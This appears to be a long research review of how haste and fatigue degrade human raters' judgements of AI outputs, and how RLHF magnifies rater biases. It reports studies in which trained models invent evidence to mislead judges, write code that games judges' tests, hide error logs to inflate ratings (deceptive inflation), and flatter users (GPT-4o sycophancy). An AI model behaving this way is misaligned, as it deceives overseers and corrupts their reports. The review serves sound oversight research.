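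Pang and colleagues labelled a question "hard" if most of the hurried readers got it wrong, which happened on 49.9% of the questions. They then gave each question in a sample to three new readers with no time limit. The majority answer was right for 89.1% of the hard questions and 97.0% of the others.

A question only counted as hard if most hurried readers had failed it, and some of those failures were bad luck. We therefore can't conclude that extra time raises accuracy on hard questions from almost nothing to 89.1%. Suppose all the questions were equally difficult and each hurried reader had a 50% chance of getting any one right. About half the questions would still count as hard, because at least three of the five readers would get them wrong, but a new group of hurried readers would do as well on those questions as on any others.

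Over the whole set, the hurried majority was right about half the time and the unhurried majority 93.5% of the time. This comparison is fairer, but the gap of more than 40 points still exaggerates how much haste usually reduces accuracy, because the question writers earned bonuses for questions that hurried readers got wrong and unhurried readers got right, and Pang and colleagues dropped questions that unhurried readers found ambiguous. The readers were also answering questions about human-written texts, which is a different task from judging an AI's answer.

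The unhurried readers didn't need much more time for each question. They took an estimated 50 to 60 minutes for 20 questions on one text, or about three minutes each, including time for some extra questions about quality. The hurried readers took a little over a minute each, including reading the options. Much of the advantage probably came from reading the text once for all 20 questions. A rater who judges only one answer about each long document can't spread out the reading this way.

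### Does another half-minute help?

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, used questions from a draft of the same collection. Judges had 90 seconds to choose between a right answer and a tempting wrong one. They saw the text alone, the text with snippets that a writer had picked from it to support each answer, or the text with both the snippets and a short argument for each answer. Writers earned five times as much for persuading a judge to pick a wrong answer as for persuading one to pick a right answer.

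People wrote these arguments, but the judges' task was otherwise close to a rater's, since they had to compare two persuasive answers without enough time to check either against the source. Snippets made judges more accurate, but adding the arguments did not help further. Judges were right 63–70% of the time with the text alone, 72–74% with snippets, and 68–72% with snippets and arguments, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer.

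In pilot rounds with 55 judges, Parrish and colleagues tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds and found almost no difference in accuracy. In the main experiment, judges who spent longer on average were no more accurate than the rest, but this is weak evidence because slow readers may take longer without checking more. Half of the judges who saw arguments finished within 57 seconds, so a two-minute limit would have made no difference to many of them.

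These results might mean that extra time doesn't help until judges have enough of it to use a better method. A 5,000-word story takes 20 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, far longer than either 60 or 120 seconds. But the results would look much the same if extra time gave a small, steady benefit. For example, a judge might read from the start, answer correctly if they reach the relevant passage, and otherwise guess between the two options. They would read 5% of the story in one minute and 10% in two, so their accuracy would rise from 52.5% to 55%. The pilots could easily have missed such a small gain. The longer limits also came in later rounds, when the judges had more practice.

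The real judges did better than this imaginary one, probably because they searched the text for key words. Most of the benefit of searching may come in the first minute. To find out whether there is a threshold, researchers would have to give people five, ten and twenty minutes for the same questions. Whether or not there is one, a developer gains little by giving judges two minutes instead of one if a proper check takes twenty.

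Parrish and colleagues also found that judges slightly preferred longer arguments and arguments with more snippets. Each extra ten words in an argument made judges 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported, and each extra snippet added 4.2 points. Longer arguments were no more likely to support the right answer. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing that hurried judges favour surface features. But every judge in the main experiment had the same 90 seconds, so the preference might have been just as strong if they had been given an hour.

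### Accepting a wrong suggestion

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) varied time pressure at random. In its second experiment, 316 people solved logic puzzles by using a set of rules to choose a medicine for a sick alien. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Half of the conditions showed two timers, including a 60-second countdown for each puzzle. The countdown turned red at zero, but people could carry on.

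The researchers measured overreliance, or how often people gave the same answer as the AI when that answer wasn't the best one. Accuracy in the table is scored from 0 to 1, with half a point for a second-best medicine.

| When people saw the AI's recommendation | Overreliance, no timers | Overreliance, timers | Accuracy, no timers | Accuracy, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | – | 0.66 | 0.51 |
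| Before answering | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| After giving a first answer | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| A random mix of all three | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

When people saw the recommendation first, the timers raised overreliance by 18 percentage points, and their average time per puzzle fell from 76 seconds to 41. This is good evidence that time pressure can make people accept more bad suggestions. But some of the increase may have come from people settling for a second-best medicine after confirming that it was correct, which isn't false approval.

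An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, with 159 people, found a smaller rise, from 0.51 to 0.56, which could have been chance. Each person alternated between working with and without a timer, and those who had worked with a timer kept much of their speed once it was gone. This would have hidden part of the effect. If raters behave the same way, removing a timer may not immediately restore careful checking.

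Timers lowered people's accuracy by 15 points when they worked alone, but by only three when they saw a recommendation first. People with little time may do well to follow an adviser that is usually right. But a developer wants raters to check the AI independently. If a rater accepts whatever the AI produced, the label gives the developer no information about whether the output was right.

### How much weight do hurried experts give an AI?

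In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. They judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half of the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers measured how far each expert had moved towards the AI:

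weight on the AI = |final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − AI|)

If an expert's first answer was 30%, the AI's was 50% and the expert's final answer was 40%, the weight would be 0.5. The average weight rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference.

This measure can rise even if experts pay no more attention to the AI. Suppose the expert ignores the AI's 50% but happens to answer 20% the second time. The weight is then 10 / (10 + 30), or 0.25. Haste makes people's estimates vary more, so some of the rise from 0.48 to 0.54 may be ordinary inconsistency.

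A real rise of this size could also be sensible. If the expert's errors and the AI's are independent, the most accurate average of the two gives the AI a weight of e² / (e² + a²), where *e* is the expert's typical error and *a* is the AI's. Working alone, the experts were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. If the AI's typical error were 14 points (an invented figure), the best weight would rise from 0.48 to 0.54. How closely this matches the observed rise depends on the invented figure, but the best weight would rise by roughly 0.06 for any AI about as accurate as the experts.

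Rosbach and colleagues also counted cases where experts changed a right judgement to a wrong one when the AI's estimate was also wrong. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for some DNA tests. This happened in 19 of 280 judgements with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. The average error in these cases was larger under time pressure, at 27.8 points compared with 19.4, but with so few cases and such varied errors, the difference could easily be chance. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that hurried experts rely more on an AI, but no evidence that they accept its mistakes more often.

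### The order of the answers

Time pressure can also make people rely less on an AI. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to do spatial puzzles and estimate quantities. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final decision. They were more likely to follow the AI when they had more time for that decision. Less time for the first answer had different effects in the two tasks.

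People who lack time to reconsider may stay with whichever answer they had first, which would explain both this result and the rise in overreliance that Swaroop and colleagues found. They would keep the AI's suggestion if they saw it before answering, but keep their own answer if they had already given one. This would fit Kruglanski and Freund's finding that time pressure strengthens first impressions. Swaroop and colleagues also cite research by Rastogi and colleagues in which people who had more time moved further from an AI's suggestion and closer to their own knowledge.

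The evidence for this explanation is patchy. In the alien puzzles, overreliance also seemed to rise, from 0.36 to 0.44, when people answered first, though this increase was smaller and less certain. The first answers were hurried too, so people may have had little confidence in them.

Overseers usually see the AI's output before they have worked out their own answer. A rater reads the response as soon as the task opens, and a programmer sees the command an agent proposes to run. If the order of the answers matters as much as these experiments suggest, haste should make overseers more likely to accept the AI's output. When raters compare two AI answers, though, this explanation predicts only that they will favour whichever makes the first strong impression.

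### Programmers with one hour or four

Puzzles and cell counts are much simpler than the work people now give to AI. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 40 experienced freelance developers to build web applications with any AI tools they liked, giving half of them one hour and the other half four.

The researchers recorded what each developer did and divided it into *n* steps. A language model then estimated how many steps, *m*, an average person would have needed without AI. The offloading score is the share of steps saved, (m − n) / m. A developer who took 100 steps on a task estimated to take 150 without AI would score 0.33.

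The average score was 0.451 with one hour and 0.308 with four. Developers with one hour reused the AI's output directly in 25.6% of the interactions that the researchers classified, compared with 11.9% for those with four hours. They rejected it less often, in 15.6% of interactions, compared with 22.8% for those with four.

Padmakumar and colleagues were testing their score, not the effect of deadlines. They took it as established that time pressure increases reliance, and treated the higher score in the one-hour group as a sign that the score worked, so using the same result as strong evidence that deadlines increase reliance would be circular. The groups did not differ significantly on other measures, including the number of AI interactions and the developers' own ratings of their mental effort. The share of code that came from AI was higher in the one-hour group, but not significantly.

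Greater reliance on the AI isn't necessarily worse judgement. A developer with one hour may have to reuse its code to finish, and much of that code may be correct. Showing that deadlines increase false approvals would have required planting bugs in the AI's code and counting how many each group accepted.

### Thinking longer and still accepting bad advice

Extra time helps only if people use it to check whether the AI is right. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) asked 52 people to diagnose a made-up bone disease in X-rays of virtual creatures, first alone and then with an AI's advice. The AI was right on 28 of 40 images. Johnson told some participants that the disease was mild and that they could earn a £1.50 bonus, and told others that it was life-threatening and that they would lose a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90%.

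People in the high-stakes group spent longer on each AI-assisted diagnosis but were no more accurate. They also accepted more of the AI's wrong advice, which contradicted Johnson's prediction that higher stakes would make people more critical.

Johnson then looked at cases where a participant's first diagnosis was right and the AI's advice was wrong. In the low-stakes group, participants who spent one standard deviation longer on such a case had about three times the odds of keeping their own diagnosis. In the high-stakes group, the estimates imply that extra time made almost no difference, because the two published odds ratios multiply to about 1 (3.09 × 0.32 = 0.99). They therefore don't support Johnson's description of high-stakes participants as deferring more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated.

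In the low-stakes group, participants who took longer were also less likely to accept the AI's advice when it was right and their own first diagnosis was wrong. They relied less on the AI whether it was right or wrong, so even in this group, longer deliberation didn't simply improve judgement. We might expect this if people had no reliable way to check a diagnosis and spent the extra time deciding whom to trust.

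The experiment varied the stakes and let people choose how long to take, so it doesn't contradict the finding that a timer can increase overreliance. People also spend longer on difficult cases, where they may have more reason to doubt themselves. But the experiment is still evidence against the rule that slower judgements are better. Giving raters ten minutes instead of two may help little if they lack the knowledge or tools to check the answer, and warning them that mistakes have serious consequences could make them defer more to the AI.

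### Repeating the same label

Raters can also become less careful without any time limit. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled 3,565 tweets, mostly in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They worked in batches over weeks, at their own pace.

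The average number of times the students gave the same label in a row grew from about 1.4–1.5 in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs as a sign that two of the students were labelling without much thought.

If that is right, the cause was fatigue or boredom, not a time limit. The students did speed up, from a median of about 20 seconds between labels to under nine, but they sped up most while agreement was still high. Agreement fell most sharply later, when their speed had levelled off. The students took about as long to label tweets they agreed on as tweets they disagreed on.

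The runs are weak evidence even of fatigue. Some repetition is inevitable when two labels are common. In the final dataset, 15% of tweets were positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. If tweets with those labels came in random order, the average run would be

1 / (1 − 0.15² − 0.42² − 0.43²) ≈ 1.6

A careful student could produce runs of 1.8 if the later batches contained more tweets of one kind. Agreement may also have fallen because the students worked side by side early on and compared notes, which would have inflated agreement in the first batches. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three students labelled within the same minute, and 0.65 on those they labelled more than a day apart.

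A rater who repeats the same verdict when judging outputs one at a time could still let a bad answer through after a run of good ones.

### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned time limits to people choosing between AI-written answers. Kirchner and colleagues gave people a fixed 45 seconds to check mathematics solutions, and Wen and colleagues, who studied false approvals after RLHF, compared models rather than time limits. These experiments show how people perform under time limits, but not how much better they would have done with more time.

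Some researchers record how long raters take but don't vary how long they are given. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took about seven minutes (419 seconds) to choose the better of two long answers to a deliberately difficult request. Choosing an answer and also marking the passages they liked and disliked took 455 seconds, 9% longer. The shortest deadline in the Bloomberg documents, three minutes, would have given these annotators less than half the time they took. Nobody knows how many of their choices would have changed, or whether the changes would have favoured the more polished answer.

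The direct evidence therefore supports only part of the claim. Hurried readers can miss what careful readers find in a long text, and a timer can make people accept more bad suggestions from an AI. But in the alien puzzles, every recommendation appeared in the same red box with the same kind of explanation. The bad suggestions looked no better than the good ones, so the extra mistakes aren't evidence that time pressure makes people favour polished outputs. That part of the claim rests on psychology experiments and the assumption that people notice layout and tone faster than they can check facts.

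Testing it would not require an especially large experiment. In the toy model of pairwise choice, haste cut the invented "tilted" rater's accuracy by 13 percentage points when the right answer was the polished one, but by 35 points when the wrong answer was. An experiment would need about 100 judgements for each of the four combinations of time limit and type of pair to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large between the two drops. For a difference half that size, it would need about 400 for each, or 1,600 in total.

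If half of those judgements took one minute and the rest took seven, the raters would work for about 107 hours. That would cost about $16,000 at $150 an hour, a rate that some specialists earn. Preparing the pairs would add to the cost. The researchers would also need more judgements if each rater did many of them, because one person's choices tend to resemble each other.

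## What does a model learn from hurried judgements?

Researchers have measured several features besides correctness that raters reward and worked out how training magnifies these preferences, but their experiments don't isolate the effect of time pressure.

### What raters reward besides correctness

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to check AI outputs for ten kinds of error and another group to rate the overall quality of the same outputs. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality ratings most, while factual errors lowered them much less. Crowdworkers can spot a refusal at a glance but have to look up facts to check them. They also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals, so factual errors may have lowered ratings less partly because nobody noticed some of them.

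In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told models to answer either confidently or cautiously, and hid this instruction from the crowdworkers. The researchers then checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was widest for confident answers. The crowdworkers also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than the models' normal answers, whereas the researchers found fewer. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their labels aren't a perfectly neutral standard.

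Longer answers also tend to win more votes. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group behind the site, added style to the Bradley–Terry model that ranks the competitors:

P(A beats B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + γ × style difference)

For length, the style difference is the gap between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, then rescaled. The estimated γ was 0.249 for length, but only 0.019 to 0.031 for bold text, headings and lists. If one unit of difference is one standard deviation, then between equally strong models, an answer that is one unit longer wins about 56% of votes, while an answer with one extra unit of headings wins less than 51%. When LMSYS left length out of the statistical model, lists seemed to matter more (γ = 0.111), probably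 because long answers contain more lists.

The correction moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added tone and emoji to the correction. A very positive tone helped a little (0.029) and a negative one hurt (−0.043), but length still had by far the largest effect (0.238). By September 2025, a rival leaderboard described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* corrected for length, formatting and loading time.

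These corrections change the rankings but not the votes, so a developer who trains on the raw votes still teaches the model to write at length. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that some developers had much more access to Arena data than others, which let them overfit their models to it.

The corrections could also remove too much, because a longer answer may be more complete. LMSYS acknowledges this and suggests randomised trials. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 as the judge instead of a person. GPT-4 preferred more detailed answers, but an answer pasted three times in a row did worse than the original. For that judge, at least, length seems to matter mainly because longer answers usually contain more information.

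Hosking and colleagues did not vary how long raters had, and Arena users have no time limit, although Wen and colleagues suggest that many spend only about a minute. Raters therefore reward confidence and length in ordinary conditions, and a time limit may or may not strengthen this tendency.

### Why more labels don't cancel a shared bias

If raters make random mistakes, a developer can collect more labels and average the mistakes out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, explain why this fails when many raters lean the same way. Theirs is a hypothesis paper about raters under psychological strain, but the equations apply equally to a shortage of time. A rater in state *s*, such as "hurried", gives each answer a score that depends on that state:

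P(A preferred to B in state s) = σ(r(A | s) − r(B | s))

The reward model fits the average of these probabilities over all the states in the data. Suppose the probability of preferring A is p₀ in normal conditions, and a share *f* of the labels come from a state that raises it by δ. Then:

P(A preferred to B) = p₀ + f × δ

The number of labels doesn't appear in this formula. In the earlier model of surface and substance, 27% of raters with unlimited time chose the polished but worse answer A, compared with 81% of raters with one minute. If half the labels came from each group, A would win 54% of the comparisons. Collecting ten thousand labels would make the estimate of 54% very precise but would not move it closer to 27%. The polished answer wins a majority once about 43% of the labels are hurried.

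Raters who share working conditions also give a less precise estimate than the same number of independent raters would. If raters work in groups of *n*, and ρ is the correlation between judgements within a group, the standard correction divides the number of raters by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, a thousand raters provide only as much information as 48 independent ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these figures as an illustration and note that nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

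Checking raters against each other doesn't remove a bias they share. If most raters are hurried, the careful minority will disagree with the majority and may look unreliable. Outsiders can rarely investigate this, because public preference data usually leave out raters' workload and how long they spent on each task.

Even careless errors can shift an average. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) analysed ratings from 100 people who scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The less consistent half, who more often gave different scores to similar prompts, rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts.

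Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistent judgements tend to be permissive. Part of the effect may be arithmetic, because a very harmful prompt's score has more room to fall than to rise. If someone scores such a prompt at 95 four times out of five and otherwise picks a number at random, their average is 86. Careless raters can raise approval rates in the same way, since a guess about an output that deserves rejection can only add approvals. In a pairwise comparison, random guessing pulls the result towards 50% but can't push it past 50%. Ghafouri and colleagues mention time pressure as a cause of snap judgements but did not measure it.

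### How training amplifies a preference

The last stage of RLHF typically maximises

average reward − β × KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their starting point. A smaller β lets the model move further. If training finds the best possible solution, then for any two answers:

new odds of A against B = old odds × exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

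When 81% of raters choose A, the reward model learns to score A about 1.46 points above the other answer. If the language model was equally likely to write either answer before training and β is 0.5, the odds after training are about 18 to 1 in favour of A, so A makes up 95% of the outputs. The table shows the same calculation for other values of β and other mixtures of raters.

| Source of the labels | Labels favouring A | A's share of outputs, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
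|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited time | 27% | 27% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| Half unlimited, half one minute | 54% | 54% | 58% | 83% |
| One minute | 81% | 81% | 95% | over 99.9% |

Amplification helps when the labels come from unhurried raters, because it makes the polished, worse answer rarer. But it can also turn a near tie in the labels into a strong tendency in the model, as the middle row shows.

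The result depends on how often the model wrote answers like A before training. With one-minute labels and a β of 0.5, a 10% share of such answers would rise to 67%, and a 0.1% share would rise to about 2%.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that training makes a feature more common if outputs with it have a higher average value of exp(r / β) than outputs without it. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) They studied sycophancy, in the sense of agreeing with a user's false belief, but the result covers any feature of an output. When β is large, the condition amounts to comparing average rewards, but when β is small, a few outputs with very high rewards can decide the outcome.

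Suppose every right answer earns 1 point. Nine in ten wrong answers earn nothing, but the tenth is persuasive and earns 4. Right answers have the higher average reward, 1 against 0.4. If half the outputs are wrong before training, training with a β of 10 reduces the share of wrong answers to 49%, but stronger training, with a β of 1, increases it to 70%. A developer who compared only the averages would expect stronger training to help. The numbers are invented, but hurried raters could plausibly create this pattern if they catch most errors and miss only the best-disguised ones.

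Shapira and colleagues also tested real reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had another model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on the questions where agreement had the higher average reward, and rarer on the rest. The experiment confirms that a bias in the reward carries through to the outputs, but it does not show that haste caused the bias.

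### When raters see only part of the work

A rater with three minutes to judge a thousand-line log will leave most of it unread. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what RLHF teaches when raters judge from an incomplete view. In its model, raters estimate what probably happened from what they can see and prefer whichever result they expect to be better, with no preference for polish itself.

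Training then rewards how good the visible part looks. Lang and colleagues prove that if the trained policy isn't truly the best, and the best policy doesn't maximise the learned reward, the trained policy must have at least one of two faults, which they call deceptive inflation and overjustification. In deceptive inflation, the policy leads raters to overestimate its work by more than the best policy would. In overjustification, it gives up some real performance so that raters underestimate its work by less.

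One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a rater gives −5 points to a failed installation with a visible error, −6 to a failure that the agent hid, and 0 to an installation it never attempted. If the log is empty, the rater can't tell a hidden failure from a skipped step. A rater who thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure gives the empty log −3, so the agent scores better by hiding the error than by showing it. Hiding the error scores worse only if the rater is more than 83% sure that an empty log means a hidden failure.

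Raters' suspicion creates a different problem. In another example, the normal log shows nothing when an installation succeeds. A rater who distrusts the lack of output will reward an agent for printing a long, detailed log, even though they would rather not read it. Such a log could also distract a rater who is short of time from more important checks.

The theorem treats what the rater sees as fixed, but a hurried rater can choose which parts of a log to read, and checking random parts would make errors harder to hide. Lang and colleagues also tried giving the learning algorithm information about what the rater could see. In small simulations, this produced the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, though they attribute one of these successes to luck. To use this method, a developer would need to know what each rater had read and what they assumed about the rest.

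### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Wen and colleagues tested much of the process by which human judgements shape a trained model. They used RLHF to train small language models of about seven billion parameters, and asked people to judge the outputs from before and after this training.

In the question-answering task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The judges were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

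Wen and colleagues used three different rewards. For question answering, they trained one reward model on people's judgements of similar arguments, made without a time limit, and another on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for programming. In a pilot study, people had run an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This simulated reward agreed with the judges almost as well as the judges agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63).

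| Reward | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs approved | Change in all approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, untimed judgements | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Question answering, Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | +14.3 points |

The models' correctness barely improved. In the first row, the judges ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

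The published figures also suggest that the judges mainly became worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, rather than more lenient. Approving another wrong output adds an error, while approving another right output removes one, so we can work out both from the changes in approvals and errors. If the share of right outputs stayed the same, the judges approved about 11, 8 and 14 more wrong outputs per 100 in the three experiments, while their approvals of right outputs changed by about −5, +1 and 0. Judges who had only become more lenient would have approved more right outputs too.

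Reduced effort doesn't explain the loss. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the arguments both before and after the model was trained, and they spent 558 seconds on the trained model's programs, compared with 540 before training. Wen and colleagues had also removed candidates who agreed blindly with the model during practice.

The question-answering models made up evidence even before training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant, and the evidence they invented after training was more believable. One model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, and a judge cited them as a reason to agree. The trained models also picked out quotations that seemed to support a wrong answer, and they argued more consistently. An untrained model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which revealed the mistake.

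After training, the model's wrong programs were more likely to pass the judges' tests without necessarily being more correct. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote, while the untrained model's program failed the first. But on the full set of tests, the trained model's program passed only 26.8%, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so judges found them harder to read and relied more on tests.

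When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness, the models became more accurate, and false approvals rose far less than with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that flaws in the rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, mainly caused the rise in false approvals.

### What the results prove about time

Every judge worked under a time limit, so the experiment can't show how much of the rise in false approvals the limit caused. Judges with an hour might have caught many of the invented quotations by searching the passage, or they might have missed the same subtle fallacies.

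Hurried labels weren't necessary for the effect either. The reward model based on untimed judgements raised false approvals by 24.1 percentage points, about the same as the one based on Arena votes (23.5). Unhurried people also have weaknesses that a model can exploit. But the similar results don't show that the time available makes no difference, because the labelling tasks also differed. The untimed judgements were verdicts on single arguments about passages, while the Arena votes compared ordinary chatbot answers.

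The programming reward most resembles a hurried judgement, because it imitates a person who runs two or three easy tests. The researchers built that shortcut into the reward, so the result shows how training on a shallow check affects a model but not whether a time limit makes people check shallowly.

Training made wrong arguments more polished but wrong programs less readable, so "legible but worse" describes only some of the outputs it favours. Both changes fit a broader rule that training favours whatever passes the check people actually make. The model's arguments become more coherent if people read them for coherence, and its programs pass a few simple tests if those are what people run. Tangled code may even help by discouraging a closer look.

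The design of the question-answering experiment may limit how far its results generalise. Wen and colleagues list the question and the answer options as the model's input during training, but not the passage. A model that couldn't read the passage couldn't have reliably quoted from it, so it would have been much more likely to invent evidence. Larger models that can read their sources might gain more from RLHF by answering correctly.

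None of the studies discussed here trained one model on hurried labels and another on careful ones. Researchers could do this by extending the rating experiment proposed earlier. They would train one model on the one-minute labels and another on the ten-minute labels, then have experts judge both without a time limit. In the surface and substance model, with a β of 0.5 and equal starting odds, the polished, worse answer would make up 95% of the one-minute model's outputs and 23% of the ten-minute model's. The real difference could be much smaller, but even a modest one would be direct evidence, which these studies lack, that a short time limit for raters produces a worse model.

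### A quick signal in ChatGPT

OpenAI missed a problem of this kind when it released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up takes a second and records how an answer feels at the time, although the user may later find that the advice was bad.

In its longer account, OpenAI describes several causes. The update combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and a new signal scores the flattering answer 2 points above the honest one. If the new signal has 20% of the total weight, the honest answer still scores 0.4 points higher overall. If it has 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher. Two changes that each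 moved 20% of the weight could therefore pass separate tests but together make the flattering answer score higher. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights, so these numbers are only illustrative.

OpenAI's checks before release included a trial with a small number of users, which measured their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage. The users seemed to like the new model. But if users reward flattery, their ratings will favour it in a trial just as they do in training. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who had spent much longer with the model, thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update because the users' response was positive.

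OpenAI later called this decision wrong and promised to give more weight to testers' judgement, even when the numbers look good. The testers' doubts suggest that longer contact with a model can reveal problems that quick ratings miss. But the testers were experienced specialists whose job was to look for problems, so the extra time may not be why they noticed them.

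## Which rules on pace, workload and staffing reduce the errors?

Medical services use several rules to protect careful judgement from haste and fatigue, but researchers have tested only some of them in randomised trials.

| Rule | Best evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy: at least six minutes' inspection | Comparisons between doctors | A few extra minutes for the fastest doctors |
| CT colonography: at least 20 minutes per scan | A proposal drawn from one observational study | At least 13% fewer scans per hour at the faster of two hospitals |
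| Laboratory slides: at most 100 a day | Regulation | Lower output from the fastest staff |
| CT colonography: a break after four scans | The same observational study, plus its authors' judgement | An eighth of a four-hour session |
| Mammography: two readers, with arbitration | A large observational study | About twice as many readings |
| Mammography: opposite reading orders | Randomised trial, which found no benefit | Almost nothing |
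| Mammography: AI decides who gets a second reader | Randomised trial, which found a benefit | 44% fewer readings |

### Minimum times

In a colonoscopy, the doctor inspects the colon while slowly withdrawing the camera. Obaro and colleagues cite research in which doctors who took less than six minutes to withdraw it had less than half the detection rate of slower colleagues. English screening data suggest that detection keeps improving up to about ten minutes. Many services now treat withdrawal time as a measure of quality. But these are comparisons between doctors, and slow doctors may also be more careful in other ways, so forcing a careless doctor to slow down might help less than the figures suggest.

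For CT colonography, Obaro and colleagues propose spending at least 20 minutes on each scan, and ideally 30 on a normal one. They chose 20 minutes because it was the average for the first scan of the day at the faster of their two hospitals, not because detection stopped improving beyond that time. Radiologists at that hospital spent an average of 17.4 minutes on normal scans, so the minimum would cut the number they read per hour by at least 13%. Obaro and colleagues accept that leaving a scan unread is worse than reading it imperfectly, so a hospital that adopts the minimum may need more radiologists.

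The colonoscopy standard applies to examinations in which the doctor finds nothing. This excludes time spent removing polyps and measures effort in the cases where a doctor might have missed something. A developer could track how long raters spend on the outputs they approve. For pairwise comparisons, the minimum time should depend on the length of the answers. At 250 words a minute, two 500-word answers take four minutes to read without checking anything.

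### Caps and breaks

US federal rules let one person examine at most 100 slides, such as cervical smears, in 24 hours, and require that 100 slides be spread over at least eight hours. This leaves an average of just under five minutes per slide and prevents someone from rushing through all 100 in a few hours. The rules also forbid laboratories from treating the limit as a target.

*Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026) cites several studies as showing that radiologists need workload limits. Some of the evidence on workload is weak, though. *Fatigue in radiology* counts Hanna's study of nearly three million examinations as support, although a constant error rate would have produced almost the same figures. Even if errors are more common on busy shifts, an employer can't work out from that alone where to set the cap.

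A cap can also cut raters' pay. Someone who earns $1.25 per five-minute task can earn $120 in eight hours by completing 96 tasks. A cap of 48 tasks would allow ten minutes for each, but the vendor would have to double the rate per task to keep the rater's income at $120.

Obaro and colleagues also suggest reading no more than four colon scans in a row. Their model session lasts four hours and contains about eight scans, with a half-hour break in the middle. This leaves 26 minutes per scan, which meets their minimum but not their 30-minute ideal. They recorded each scan's position in the day but not when radiologists rested, so they have no direct evidence that the break works. If the odds of finding polyps fall 7% with each scan and the break restores detection completely, radiologists would find polyps in 11.2% of patients in the session, instead of 9.9% without the break.

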